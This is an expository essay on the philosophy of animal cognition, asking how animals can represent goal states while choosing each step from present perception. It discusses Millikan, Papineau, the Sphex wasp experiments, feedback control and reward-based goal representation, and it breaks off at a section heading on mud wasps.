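# Goal-directed animals without planning: representing a goal state while acting on present perception

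## What the question is and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour organised around bringing about some state of affairs, such as having food in the stomach or being out of a cat's reach. People often do this by planning, which means thinking a course of action through before starting it. Other animals also find their way to food and shelter, sometimes by long and complicated routes, and philosophers and biologists disagree about how much of this takes planning, or any thought at all. An animal might also do something between planning and reflex, representing the state of affairs it is trying to reach but choosing each step from what it perceives at that moment.

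A mouse and a person are both hungry in the same house at night. The mouse leaves its nest through a gap in the skirting board because a gap is something to squeeze through. It then runs along the foot of the wall because that is something to run along. Where the wall ends, it smells spilled oats and follows the smell to them. It never needs to have anything in mind beyond the next stretch. The person, upstairs in bed, remembers that she locked the kitchen door and left the key in a coat, so she goes to the coat first. Nothing she can see from the bedroom makes a key useful. She fetches it because she has pictured herself at the locked door without it.

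Most of what people do is closer to the mouse's way. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2025) describes someone going for a snack. The perceived steps of the staircase guide the feet, the walls and floor guide the walk into the kitchen, and the sight of the refrigerator guides the hand that opens it. A chimpanzee living in the house, she adds, might get a snack in exactly the same way. In an earlier paper, *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan (2014) remarks that driving a car, hoeing a garden and getting dinner usually involve little or no reasoning. She also adds a represented goal, which the story of the mouse lacks. In everyday human activity, and she thinks in much of what the higher animals do, the person or animal represents a goal and fills in the steps towards it from the opportunities that turn up along the way.

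Suppose the mouse has an inner state, distinct from its hunger, that represents being at the oats and helps determine which way the mouse turns at the foot of the wall. Suppose also that the mouse never represents the journey. Such an animal is present-bound. It represents goal states (the states of affairs its behaviour is directed at bringing about), but it chooses each action from present perception and what it has learned, without representing a future course of events. What would such a mind consist of, and what could it do and not do, compared with a mind that plans?

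### Representations, affordances and points of view

A representation is an inner state whose job is to correspond to something, so that behaviour guided by it goes wrong when the correspondence fails. Correlation without such a job is not enough, because a representation can be mistaken or fail in some related way. A mouse's heartbeat speeds up when a cat is near, but nobody would call a fast heartbeat mistaken. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists examples of how representations succeed or fail: beliefs are true or false, desires are satisfied or not, and the body executes motor instructions correctly or incorrectly.

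The honeybee's dance, which one bee performs for others after finding nectar, shows how a representation's function can determine what it represents. In an example from Shea's review *R.G. Millikan, Varieties of Meaning, 2004, MIT Press*, a vertical dance with three waggles sends the watching bees, say, 150 metres towards the sun. Such flights have helped hives survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents nectar there. Rotating the dance rotates the represented direction. If there is no nectar, the bees have followed the dance correctly but wasted the trip. The dance is outside the bees, but Millikan suggests in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* that putting the maker of such a map, the map and its reader inside a single animal produces a primitive cognition.

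Correspondence can run in either of two directions. Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, separates inner states that help an animal only if its surroundings already match them from inner states whose job is to get the surroundings to match. A mouse's representation of where the oats are belongs with the former, its representation of being at the oats with the latter. That second representation is not false while the mouse is still in its nest. It fails if the mouse, guided by it, ends up somewhere else. (The simplest representations do both jobs at once, and Millikan's name for them is pushmi-pullyu.)

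An affordance is something in the surroundings that an animal perceives as an opportunity for a particular action, such as a hole to hide in. The term comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. Affordances depend on the animal's body and abilities, so a gap in a skirting board is a way out for a mouse but not for a cat. They also depend on where the animal is, because a mouse can hide in a hole only if it can tell which way to run.

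For that reason, the perception of affordances is egocentric. An egocentric representation describes how things are related to the animal, for instance "food ahead and to the left", so it has to change whenever the animal turns. An objective representation describes how things are related to one another, for instance "the oats are between the stove and the back door". It stays correct when the animal moves because it leaves out where the animal is. Millikan stresses that this omission also prevents it from guiding the animal by itself, since the animal has to start from where it is.

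### What acting on present perception rules out

A present-bound animal may remember where it ate yesterday, have skills that took weeks to learn, and even have a mental map. But these can influence its choice of a step only in combination with what it perceives now.

Millikan believes that honeybees have a map that records the positions of landmarks relative to other landmarks. Her account of how such a map would work does not depend on whether they do, which is an empirical question. The bee sees a landmark, matches it to a place on its map, and combines the two to get the direction of the hive from its current position. She counts this as a simple inference because the perception and the map share a term, the landmark, as two premises of an argument do. The hive is out of sight but exists now, and the bee need not represent its own arrival there or anything that will happen on the way.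 A bee flying home by map can therefore be wholly present-bound.

An animal with the same limits can still do a great deal by learning. Millikan imagines an animal that has no map, only memories of paths it has taken, linked in a network. When it wants to go home, a signal spreads through the network from home, weakening with each link, and the animal takes whichever path sends the strongest signal to the place where it is standing. It behaves as though it foresaw where the path led, but it relies only on what happened on earlier trips. It takes detours because the network doesn't record how the paths are positioned relative to each other. Millikan grants that an animal whose behavior is built from long, branching chains of affordances could reach its goals from many different starting points, but she still finds it natural to say that such an animal "did not think".

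The restriction excludes choosing by a represented future. An animal chooses this way if it represents what would result from going left and from going right, then turns according to which it prefers. This is look-ahead, which means representing the results of possible actions, one after another, before taking any of them. A single step of look-ahead puts an animal outside the class. Millikan's simplest example is thinking ahead to what will happen if one acts on an inviting affordance, and then going forward or drawing back. She also points out that this goes hardly further than perceiving a solid object as having a back, so the border may not be sharp.

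Whether an animal is present-bound or looking ahead can depend on details an onlooker cannot see. An animal that heads straight for a place on its map is present-bound, but one that uses the same map to trace two routes and compare where each would leave it is looking ahead. Millikan raises a similar difficulty in her 2014 paper when she writes of people and animals understanding how reaching one goal and then another will lead to a further goal. If this means only that the mouse, on reaching the end of the wall, is ready to notice the smell of oats because oats have followed walls before, it is learned skill. But if the mouse runs through the sequence to decide whether to set out, it has a plan.

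The key in the coat is a better test than the route. A present-bound animal could learn to carry a key if doing so had helped it in the past, but without that history it could not work out that it was going to need one. Representing the goal of being at the oats would not help, because that representation does not by itself include the locked door. A goal is a state that has not come about yet, but whether representing one already counts as thinking about the future is a separate question.

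### Three things that go by the name of goal-directedness

Saying that an animal acts for a goal may mean only that its behaviour has a biological purpose. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan defines the biological purpose of a behaviour as whatever useful effects it has had often enough in the history of the species to help explain why the species still has the mechanisms that produce it. Her example is a mouse, Amos, running across her kitchen floor away from the cat. He is also running towards a broom, between a black square and a tomato stain, and towards London. Only "away from the cat" describes the biological purpose of his running, because getting away from predators kept his ancestors alive.

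A behavior can have a purpose that the animal doesn't represent. For example, a blink covers the eye and also briefly disentangles the lashes from the eyebrow. Its purpose is to cover the eye, because that keeps sand out, but neither the eye nor its owner has to represent this purpose in order to blink. A learned purpose doesn't have to be represented either. If you reward my blinks with smiles, my blinks acquire the new purpose of producing smiles, though I may never have thought of it.

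A stronger claim is that the animal represents its goal. On Millikan's account, such an animal achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner models, including something like blueprints of the outcomes to be brought about. She calls these purposes "intentional" in the philosophical sense, meaning that they involve something that is about something else, not that they are deliberate. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes representing things in order to complete a task from representing what it is to have completed it. A mouse that bolts for a hole must in some way represent the hole, but that doesn't show that it represents being safe inside. A goal-state representation is a representation of that outcome itself, separate from the signal, such as hunger or alarm, that triggers the action.

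A plan is a course of action that an animal represents and adopts before carrying it out. An animal can represent a goal without having a plan for reaching it, just as a blueprint shows the finished house but not when the plumber should come. It can also have biological purposes without representing any of them. The present-bound animal has purposes and represents at least some of its goals, but it has no plans.

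The eyeblink can still have a purpose in the full, literal sense. Millikan's book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) opens with a person trying not to blink while the reflex works to make her blink. According to Raiskums's (2005) chapter-by-chapter review in *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, Millikan argues that no interesting theoretical line separates the two purposes. Both come from some form of selection. If she is right, a biologist who calls a reflex purposive is speaking literally. But this is a claim about the animal's ancestry, and it does not show that the animal represents anything.

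### Dennett's four creatures and Millikan's question

Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" is the best-known ranking of minds by how they come to act well. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) traces it through two of Dennett's books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error in their lifetimes. Popperian creatures can try out an action internally and discard it if the result looks bad. They are named after Karl Popper because, in his phrase, their hypotheses die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, think with tools they get from their society, above all language.

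The present-bound animal does not fit neatly on any floor of the tower. It learns, so it is at least Skinnerian, and it does not test actions in its head, so it is not Popperian. Yet it may have a map and a represented goal, and the idea of trial and error accounts for neither. The tower sorts creatures by where behaviour is tested. Millikan set out to build a similarly broad framework based on the forms that inner representations can take, first within perception and then in thought as it becomes free of perception. Her bee with its map can therefore make an inference and still be, as she puts it, far removed from a Popperian creature.

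The seven chapters of Part IV of *Varieties of Meaning* do this at length. Shea describes them as a step-by-step treatment of the stages between the bee's dance and human thought, which philosophers had neglected because they tended to treat all representation as one kind of thing. According to Raiskums's summary, Millikan begins with representations that present a fact and direct an action at once. She then asks how representations of objects, of places and times, and of goal states could become separate from this combined form, and ends with what is unique to people.

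An animal is instinct-controlled to the extent that inherited dispositions fix which goals arise in it and which perceived opportunities count. Thought-based planning is choosing a course of action by look-ahead that can go beyond the scene now perceived. Instinct concerns where goals come from and planning concerns how an animal picks its steps, so the two are not strict opposites. Millikan firmly attributes what animals prepare for to instinct. She writes in 2025 that members of a species build the same dams and webs in the same way because the usefulness of these projects was discovered in the species' evolution, not by the animals now building them.

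Millikan credits animals with more capacity for planning than one might expect. According to Springle's *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, her 2006 essay "Styles of Rationality" treats rationality as the ability to make trials and errors in one's head. One form takes place within perception, as the animal considers the things around it that it could climb, pick up or hide behind, and Millikan speculates that some nonhuman animals have it. The other form concerns facts beyond perception. It requires a thinker who can recognise that two representations contradict each other and correct them, and she thinks that only people can do this. In Raiskums's similar account of the chapter on how goals arise, the animal searches by trial and error among affordances, putting together pieces of what it knows, until it envisions a complete path.

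Millikan mainly distinguishes animals that search among what they perceive from people, who can also search among facts they merely know. The definition of a present-bound animal is stricter, because it counts even a search among perceived things as look-ahead if the animal represents the results before it moves. Some of the animals Millikan has in mind would therefore not qualify. A monkey that looks over a tree and tries out two ways up in its head before climbing is considering only what it perceives, but it still chooses by representing a future result. It is unclear how firmly Millikan would now defend her 2006 picture. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, she notes that she wrote the essay twenty years earlier and would have to think again about whether other animals are rational in any sense.

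## Perception that tells an animal what to do next

The simplest animals in Millikan's framework do not search among anything. A fly passes in front of a frog, a signal runs along the frog's optic nerve, and the tongue snaps out. The signal varies with when and at what angle the fly passes, and the snap varies in the same way with the signal. One inner state therefore represents where the fly is and directs where the tongue should go. Her name for a representation that does both, pushmi-pullyu, comes from the animal with a head at each end in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. She also takes it that nothing can hold the response back, so even a frog with a full stomach snaps at the next fly. (She is using the frog as an illustration, and real frogs may be less rigid.)

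Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that a state which both describes a situation and directs action is more primitive than a belief or a desire. On this view, the frog's state is not a combination of a belief about the fly and a desire to eat it. Millikan's example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call represents food as being where the hen is, and it directs the chicks to go there. It makes a chick run over directly, so the chick does not need to form the belief that there is food by the hen, consult its wish to eat, and conclude that it should go.

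Separate beliefs and desires are harder to use than a single representation that combines them. To go and eat the food by the hen, a chick would need both a belief that food is there and a desire for food. An animal gains from having the two separately only if it can already put them together, which takes a simple form of practical reasoning. The combined form therefore needs less machinery. Millikan expects that it also evolved first, on the separate ground that organisms often evolve by splitting one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones.

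She thinks people still use the combined form. A human intention is probably pushmi-pullyu too, because it both directs a person to do something and describes what they are going to do, so they can plan the rest of their day around it. But an intention adds something to the person's picture of their future, whereas the frog's signal only makes where the tongue goes depend on where the fly is.

Such signals can have very little content. The signal that triggers an eyeblink varies only in its timing. The honeybee's dance varies with the direction and distance of nectar, but as Millikan points out, no change to the dance would make it represent how far the nectar is from an oak tree, and a bee cannot signal by dancing that there is no nectar in the meadow. The dance also has no separate parts for the nectar and the sun, whereas the translation "there is nectar 150 metres towards the sun" has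 a word for each, and either could be replaced with another word.

Whether a representation is pushmi-pullyu depends on how the animal uses it. If the dance leads a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map, and the bee uses the mark only to fly there, Millikan counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu too.

### How hunger turns a command into an opportunity

Millikan writes that for the first few days of its life, a rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks, whether or not it is hungry. The touch triggers sucking in the same way that the sight of a fly triggers a frog to snap. A few days later, the same touch makes the pup suck only if it is hungry.

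Sucking now depends on two signals, hunger and the touch of a nipple against the face. The hunger signal is pushmi-pullyu, since it indicates that the body is short of food and directs the pup to suck. But a hungry pup with no nipple against its face cannot act on that signal. A healthy frog that gets a correct signal about a fly already has what it needs to respond, whereas the pup's hunger signal can be correct and achieve nothing. Millikan gives a similar example of a small animal that sees a shadow glide over the ground, as a hawk's would. The shadow directs the animal to take cover, but the animal can't do so until it finds some.

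When the nipple touches a pup that is full, the touch still produces a signal, but the signal does not reach the nerves that control sucking, so the pup feels the nipple and does nothing. With hunger as a gate, the touch is no longer a command to suck. The pup's inner state still varies with where the nipple is, and would guide its sucking if it were hungry. Millikan identifies this state with what Gibson called the perception of an affordance, in this case the perception of something to suck.

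This also removes a puzzle about Gibson's affordances, which he described as possibilities for action. It is hard to see how anyone could perceive a possibility, because a possibility does not reflect light or press on the skin. In Millikan's account, the pup perceives only the nipple, and the "possibility" is the fact that the pup has a response ready but switched off.

Millikan's two papers classify this state slightly differently. The 1995 paper treats a perceived affordance as already pushmi-pullyu, on the grounds that there is no reason to represent what an animal can do unless the animal sometimes does it. *Some Different Ways to Think* says that the state in the full pup only has the potential to become pushmi-pullyu, since it directs nothing until the pup is hungry again. The second description fits the pup better because it captures what has changed since the pup's first days.

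Gating gives the pup some independence from whatever touches it, but not a represented goal. The hunger signal determines when the pup should try to feed. It contains no information about what being fed is like or how the pup would have to be positioned to feed.

### Chains of affordances

A frog with a fly in front of it needs only one action to get fed, but most of the time there is no fly. Millikan suggests that one could tell the whole story of perception and cognition as the development of better ways to reach a position where a single action is enough. An animal can wait or wander about at random. It can wait somewhere promising, as a frog does when it sits where flies gather. It can also respond to things that are not food but make food more likely. For example, a baby that feels a touch on its cheek turns towards the touch, which makes it more likely to feel a nipple at its mouth.

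Responses of this kind can form long chains, because each action can put the animal where it will probably perceive the next opportunity. The mouse that squeezed through the gap in the skirting board was following such a chain. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a mouse that stays in its nest has a probability of 0.05 of finding food there in the next hour. If it goes out instead, the gap leads it to a wall with probability 0.8. The wall brings it within smelling distance of food with probability 0.6, and following the smell gets it to the food with probability 0.5. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked, so the probability that the whole chain works is

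0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

That is nearly five times as good as waiting. But if the mouse also needed a fourth cue that worked only one time in five, the product would fall to 0.048, and it would do slightly better to stay at home. (This ignores the cat.)

Branches raise the mouse's chance of reaching food. Suppose that when the wall leads to no smell of food, the mouse can try a cupboard door that gets it to food with probability 0.3. This adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096 to the original chain's probability of 0.24, for a total of 0.336.

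Mice run along walls because they descend from mice that did so and found more food than mice that did not. The mouse itself does none of this arithmetic, and it doesn't have to recognise that the links belong together. Millikan imagines a snake that chases a mouse by sight, strikes at it by its warmth and swallows it by its smell. If the snake perceived only affordances, it would perceive something to chase, then something to strike and then something to swallow, without perceiving them as the same mouse. According to her, the story that some real snakes are like this is largely apocryphal.

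### Gallistel's lattice hierarchy

Millikan uses the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's "lattice hierarchy", described in his 1980 book, to show how a nervous system might organise such chains. At the top are drives such as hunger and fear. An active drive makes certain responses easier to trigger. When something around the animal triggers one of them, that response produces a movement or makes further responses easier to trigger. Hunger makes a mouse more likely to follow the smell of food, and following the smell makes it more likely to bite what it finds. The structure is a lattice rather than a simple chain of command because several drives can share a response. For example, a mouse runs along the same wall to get to the oats and to get away from the cat.

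Differences in readiness can also determine which action an animal takes. If a mouse sees two gaps and other cues suggest that one is more likely to lead to food, a mouse that is readier to enter that gap will tend to take it without comparing where the two lead. Some drives need no outside trigger, because they appear as the animal matures or come and go in cycles. Gallistel thought that simple acts also tend to become ready by themselves, and that this explains why animals aimlessly mix bits of behaviour in play.

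An animal can learn a great deal and still work this way. Experience adds links to the lattice and changes their strength, but on Millikan's view the lattice remains the same kind of structure. She leaves open whether a given animal can add a link it has no current use for, for instance by learning where water is when it is not thirsty.

She says that such an animal need not think because every part of the lattice is a readiness to do something. The animal has no record of how things are apart from what it might do about them, and its drives represent nothing about a goal beyond when to pursue it. It also never has to combine two representations to reach a third. Her claim is partly a decision about how to use the word "think", which someone else could apply to any flexible, successful behaviour. But the things she lists as missing are real differences between this animal and one that reasons.

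### Papineau's ladder

David Papineau, a philosopher who also holds that what an inner state represents depends on its biological function, describes simple agents by the rules they follow. In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), he starts with an agent that does the same thing whatever happens, and each later agent takes more into account. The table illustrates each rule with a rat pup, where R is a response, C is a condition the animal can detect, and D is a need.

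| Rule | What a pup following it would do |
|---|---|
| Do R | Suck all the time |
| If C, do R | Suck whenever a nipple touches its face |
| If C and D, do R | Suck when a nipple touches its face and it is hungry |
| If several needs are active, follow the rule for the strongest | When hungry and cold, suck or crawl towards the warmth of the litter, depending on which need is greater |
| Acquire rules like these through reward | Crawl towards a smell after finding milk near it |

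Millikan's pup moves from the second rule to the third in its first days of life. The ladder ranks rules by complexity and is not a family tree. Godfrey-Smith repeats the usual warning that evolution branches, although he thinks some important inventions might still fall into a natural order. An animal can also follow rules from different rungs at once, as when a person who chooses carefully between two barbers still blinks by the second rule.

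In *Human Minds*, Papineau is willing to speak of a rudimentary practical inference once the rules that guide an animal take its needs into account. On his account, a drive represents the outcome that it exists to bring about. The pup's disposition to suck when it feels a nipple represents the causal fact that sucking in those conditions brings milk. The drive, the disposition and the feel of the nipple together produce sucking, much as a wish and two premises might lead a person to act. One could object that a disposition is not a representation of a fact. Papineau replies that any disposition must have a physical basis in the animal, which interacts with the drive and the perception just as a sentence-like premise would.

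Such premises have limited use, as Papineau shows with an imaginary primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when they threaten it. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, the animal will not shake the tree, because only hunger makes it ready to do that. In a sense it has all the information it needs, since one of its dispositions embodies the fact that shaking produces apples and another embodies the fact that throwing apples drives predators away. If an apple happened to fall, the animal would throw it. A chain of affordances can link two responses only when the surroundings, or an earlier response, supply what comes between them. Papineau is more willing than Millikan to speak of inference in such a simple animal, but both would expect it to behave the same way.

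In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, Papineau (2001) used a limit of this kind to distinguish animals from people. He held that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, whereas people can learn a new means by observation. In *Human Minds*, he rejects a closely related claim, that no animal can choose a means unless it or its ancestors have experienced that means leading to that end. His counterexample is Pavlov's dog, which has often heard a bell just before food appeared and now approaches the feeding place when it hears the bell alone. It does this by combining a link between bells and food with its disposition to approach food, and neither it nor its ancestors need ever have gained anything by approaching at the sound of a bell. The dog can still be present-bound, because the bell need only trigger the state that the sight of food used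 to trigger, and the dog does not have to picture itself eating.

### The Sphex wasp

None of these rules refers to success. An animal following "If C and D, do R" keeps doing R as long as C and D hold. Often this is harmless, as when milk ends the pup's hunger and the pup stops sucking. It is riskier when the benefit of a step comes much later, because finishing the step may not relieve any need. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* suggest that an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations will repeat steps to no effect because it does not represent what success would be. Their example is the digger wasp Sphex.

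A female Sphex wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, and drags it to the entrance as food for her young. She leaves it there while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In the famous version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes down again without it. This happens forty times. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story this way in a 1963 book about the brain. Dennett referred to it for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is merely mechanical. Millikan used the story in *Varieties of Meaning* to suggest that the wasp does not understand the purpose of her actions well enough to know when she has achieved it.

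In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did repeat it forty times with one wasp, and the other wasps he tried in her colony were just as persistent. But in a colony some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three rounds and dragged it straight into the burrow, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, in another place, the wasps were fooled every time. Fabre concluded that the stubborn wasps were the normal ones and the others a clever minority. He gave no reason, but the conclusion suited his belief that God had created each species with its instincts already fixed.

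Besides the second colony, the popular version leaves out a repeat of the test by the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who got a different result. They moved a wasp's grasshopper five times on one day, four times on the next and seven times on the last day of the experiment, and each time she then took it straight in. Keijzer found the story and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph of *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which Wooldridge listed among his references. Wooldridge mentioned neither the Peckhams nor Fabre, and the omission of Fabre's name made the story hard for his readers to check.

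Later researchers got mixed results. Gerard Baerends, one of the early ethologists, could make wasps of another genus, Ammophila, repeat the visit up to twenty times before they gave it up. Walter Teschner confirmed this in 1959, but in a related species he never got more than three or four repetitions. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test in a five-year study of Sphex, published in 1985. For each of 31 wasps, she tried to move the prey to fifteen different spots. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in from one of the new spots, five stopped searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

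It is also unclear whether going back down is a mistake. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to pull. Parasites are often nearby, so another inspection might be worthwhile. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. On steep ground, caterpillars slide away even when no experimenter moves them. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times, then grabbed it by the middle and held it back with her legs while she turned.

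Part of the moral still holds, since twelve of Brockmann's wasps rechecked a burrow fifteen times. This is what one would expect if the position of the prey triggers the next step, and it fits Baerends's description of the behaviour as a chain in which each action normally provides the conditions for the next. But the rechecking doesn't show that the wasp has no representation of a stocked burrow. Similarly, a well-trained rat may work for food it no longer wants, but this doesn't show that rats have no goals.

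Breaking the routine does not show that a wasp represented a goal either. Baerends thought that an internal state makes a group of actions available to the wasp, and that she can escape the loop by switching to another action in the group. On his view, the routine is so hard to break because the state behind drawing in the prey is a low-level one that leaves her few alternatives. An animal run by a lattice hierarchy could escape in the same way. The cricket test cannot settle whether the wasp is mindless, as the usual story concludes from the repetition, or thoughtful, as someone might conclude from the exceptions.

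An Ammophila wasp looks after several nests at once. She inspects each without bringing prey, and how much she brings later depends on what she finds. Baerends added caterpillars to artificial nests or removed them, and showed that she was responding to the nest's contents and that a single inspection could affect her behaviour through that day and even the next. The nest was out of sight by then, so she must have retained something about its state. The inspection may have left her with a representation of the nest as it ought to be, or it may only have adjusted how ready she was to hunt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to interfere with what an animal is making and see whether it corrects the result.

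## What it takes to represent a goal state

An animal can correct a result only if it has something to check the result against. The simplest mechanism of this kind is a comparator, which holds a reference value and subtracts from it the value it currently perceives:

error = reference − perceived value.

A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C has an error of 3 degrees, and it runs the heater until the error falls to zero. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer. The thermostat needs no information about windows, because cold air changes the error the same way wherever it comes from.

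William T. Powers and his associates developed this idea into a general theory of behaviour, perceptual control theory, which holds that animals act to keep their perceptions close to reference levels. Cziko (2000), in *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, uses the theory to explain how animals reach the same result by different movements. A driver's arm and leg movements differ on every trip to work because the traffic and weather change. By continually comparing the car's position with where it should be, the driver can correct for an unfamiliar gust of wind.

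Suppose a mouse has a comparator whose reference is being at the oats. When what it smells and touches matches the reference, it can stop running. If the mismatch remains after it follows the wall, it can try the cupboard instead. A mouse without the reference could do some of this too, because hunger would keep it moving until it ate. But storing food for winter doesn't make a mouse feel fuller, so its stomach cannot signal that the store is big enough.

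An animal needs more than the error to choose its next action. A thermostat only has to detect whether the room is too cold, because its only possible response is to turn on the heater. An animal that detects it is not yet at the oats still has to choose which way to turn. It could use an inherited or learned link between a kind of error and a kind of action, or it could try something and see whether the error shrinks. Neither method requires look-ahead.

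The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by trial and error. It swims straight as long as it senses that it is getting closer to food. Otherwise it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Cziko counts this as purposeful behaviour, but the bacterium only has to register whether it is getting closer. It needs no internal state that corresponds to having reached the food, so it can have a purpose without representing a goal state.

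Subtraction also requires both values to be of the same kind, since a thermostat cannot subtract a humidity from a temperature. Similarly, an animal that compares its situation with a goal needs to represent both in the same terms. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan suggests that animals evolved a common system for representing both, and that representing the goal state was the first step in separating description from direction. The frog does not need to represent a goal state, because a single snap of the tongue completes its response.

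### Does a thermostat have a goal?

A thermostat's setting seems to fit the definition of a representation. Its function is to make the room match the setting, and the heating has failed if the room stays colder than that. An engineer gave the setting this function, but evolution has produced similar temperature controls in animals. A mouse shivers when its body gets too cold, and few people would conclude from this that it represents the goal of being warm.

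One reason for doubt is that the setting may be only a threshold. "If the room is below 20 °C, heat it" describes the same device without mentioning a goal, and it has the form of Papineau's rule "If C, do R". As long as the device can do only one thing, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. But another device might also be able to close the window and draw the curtains, and turning one dial from 20 to 22 might change when it does all three. If the device followed separate rules, each rule would have to be changed, so it is more natural to say that it uses one representation of an outcome to control several actions. On this view, representing a goal is a matter of degree, and an ordinary thermostat barely represents one.

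In his 1989 essay "Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals", the ethologist David McFarland reserved the term "goal-directed" for systems in which an explicit representation of the goal guides behaviour. Reaching the same end from many starting points is not evidence of such a representation. In McFarland's example, a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, although nothing in the marble represents the bottom. He also doubted that animals are generally goal-directed in this sense, because an animal has to balance food against danger and warmth from moment to moment, and pursuing one represented goal could lead it to ignore the rest. This is a good argument against goals that nothing can interrupt, but an animal could also represent a goal and drop it when a cat appears.

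Michael Tomasello, a psychologist, gives feedback control a much larger role in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). His agents have goals, perceive how things stand, and act to reduce the difference. He takes lizards as his model of the earliest vertebrates that worked this way, and thinks mammals added the ability to consider possible actions before choosing one. His lizard is close to a present-bound animal. The philosopher Tyler Burge, in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), thinks agency began earlier and without representation. A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating its many cilia in a coordinated way, and Burge counts this swimming as something the whole organism does. Burge and Tomasello disagree partly about what to call agency. If Burge is right, showing that an animal acts does not show that it represents what it is acting for.

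### Drives and preferences

Hunger is more like a comparator's error signal than its reference, since it can get the mouse moving without representing the oats. The philosopher Kim Sterelny based an account of motivation on such states, or drives, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) that, for Sterelny, a drive signals a departure from the body's proper balance, sometimes by producing a feeling such as thirst, while a preference represents a goal state in the outside world and can be used in reasoning about how to reach it. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks if it could simply feel thirsty.

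Sterelny thinks most animals would gain little from having preferences. Animals are often deceived by other organisms. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by imitating the flashes of a potential mate. Animals can therefore benefit from representations of their surroundings that combine many cues and can guide many different actions. But an animal's organs have nothing to gain by deceiving one another, so Sterelny expects signals of bodily need to be reliable. A built-in ranking can then determine which drive prevails. He thinks preferences become useful when an animal has a large range of possible actions, when its needs change or are new to its species, or when the strongest drive should not automatically prevail. In his view, only hominids and perhaps a few other species have preferences.

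Spurrett replies that the inside of the body is harder to monitor than this suggests. Sweeteners with no food value set off receptors for sugar. A person's sense of how warm they are has to combine signals from receptors that are unevenly distributed. The nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. In *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018), he adds that a fixed ranking is wasteful. It can work in simple cases, such as the sea slug, which eats almost anything but spares its own eggs because a hormone released during laying suppresses eating. But if thirst always outranks hunger, a mouse that is very hungry and slightly thirsty will leave a pile of oats for a drop of water. A mouse that gives the water a value of 2 and the oats a value of 9 will choose the oats.

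Spurrett calls these values preferences, and he thinks many animals have them, including some insects. He cites experiments in which activity in the circuits that produce each eye movement varied with the expected reward before the eyes moved. His preferences are more modest than Sterelny's, because they represent how much an action is worth in the present circumstances, not necessarily what the action is for. The number 9 doesn't represent oats, and the mouse would choose the same way if past rewards had simply attached a 9 to turning left. An animal could therefore balance its needs very well without representing any goal state.

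*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the same issue more formally, using the distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from numerical rewards, researchers usually express a goal by assigning a number to each experience. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling all the rewards would leave the agent with the same preferences. Abel and Ho suggest that rewards get their meaning from which ways of behaving they rank above others.

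Some goals cannot take this form. Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021 that if one divides ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable, it is sometimes impossible to find rewards for individual situations that rank every acceptable one higher. For example, suppose a mouse keeps passing two junctions in turn, and that it should turn the same way at both, though it doesn't matter which way. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second, after any discount for delay. Turning left twice has to be better than turning left and then right:

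L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, so L₂ > R₂.

But turning right twice also has to be better than turning right and then left:

R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, so R₂ > L₂.

A mouse whose goal is to turn the same way twice needs to remember its first turn, because the reward for the second depends on it. Assigning each turn a separate value cannot represent this goal.

Abel and Ho also expect goals to combine with one another and with new knowledge. In their example, one of a rat's goals is to get a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to get the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes for these goals might take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combined the goals, it would find a route that collected all three.

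An experimenter can test whether an animal represents a goal state by changing the outcome without changing the animal's needs or the signals that prompt it to act. For example, the experimenter can make a familiar food unappealing to a rat or damage something an animal is building.

### Smith's mud wasps

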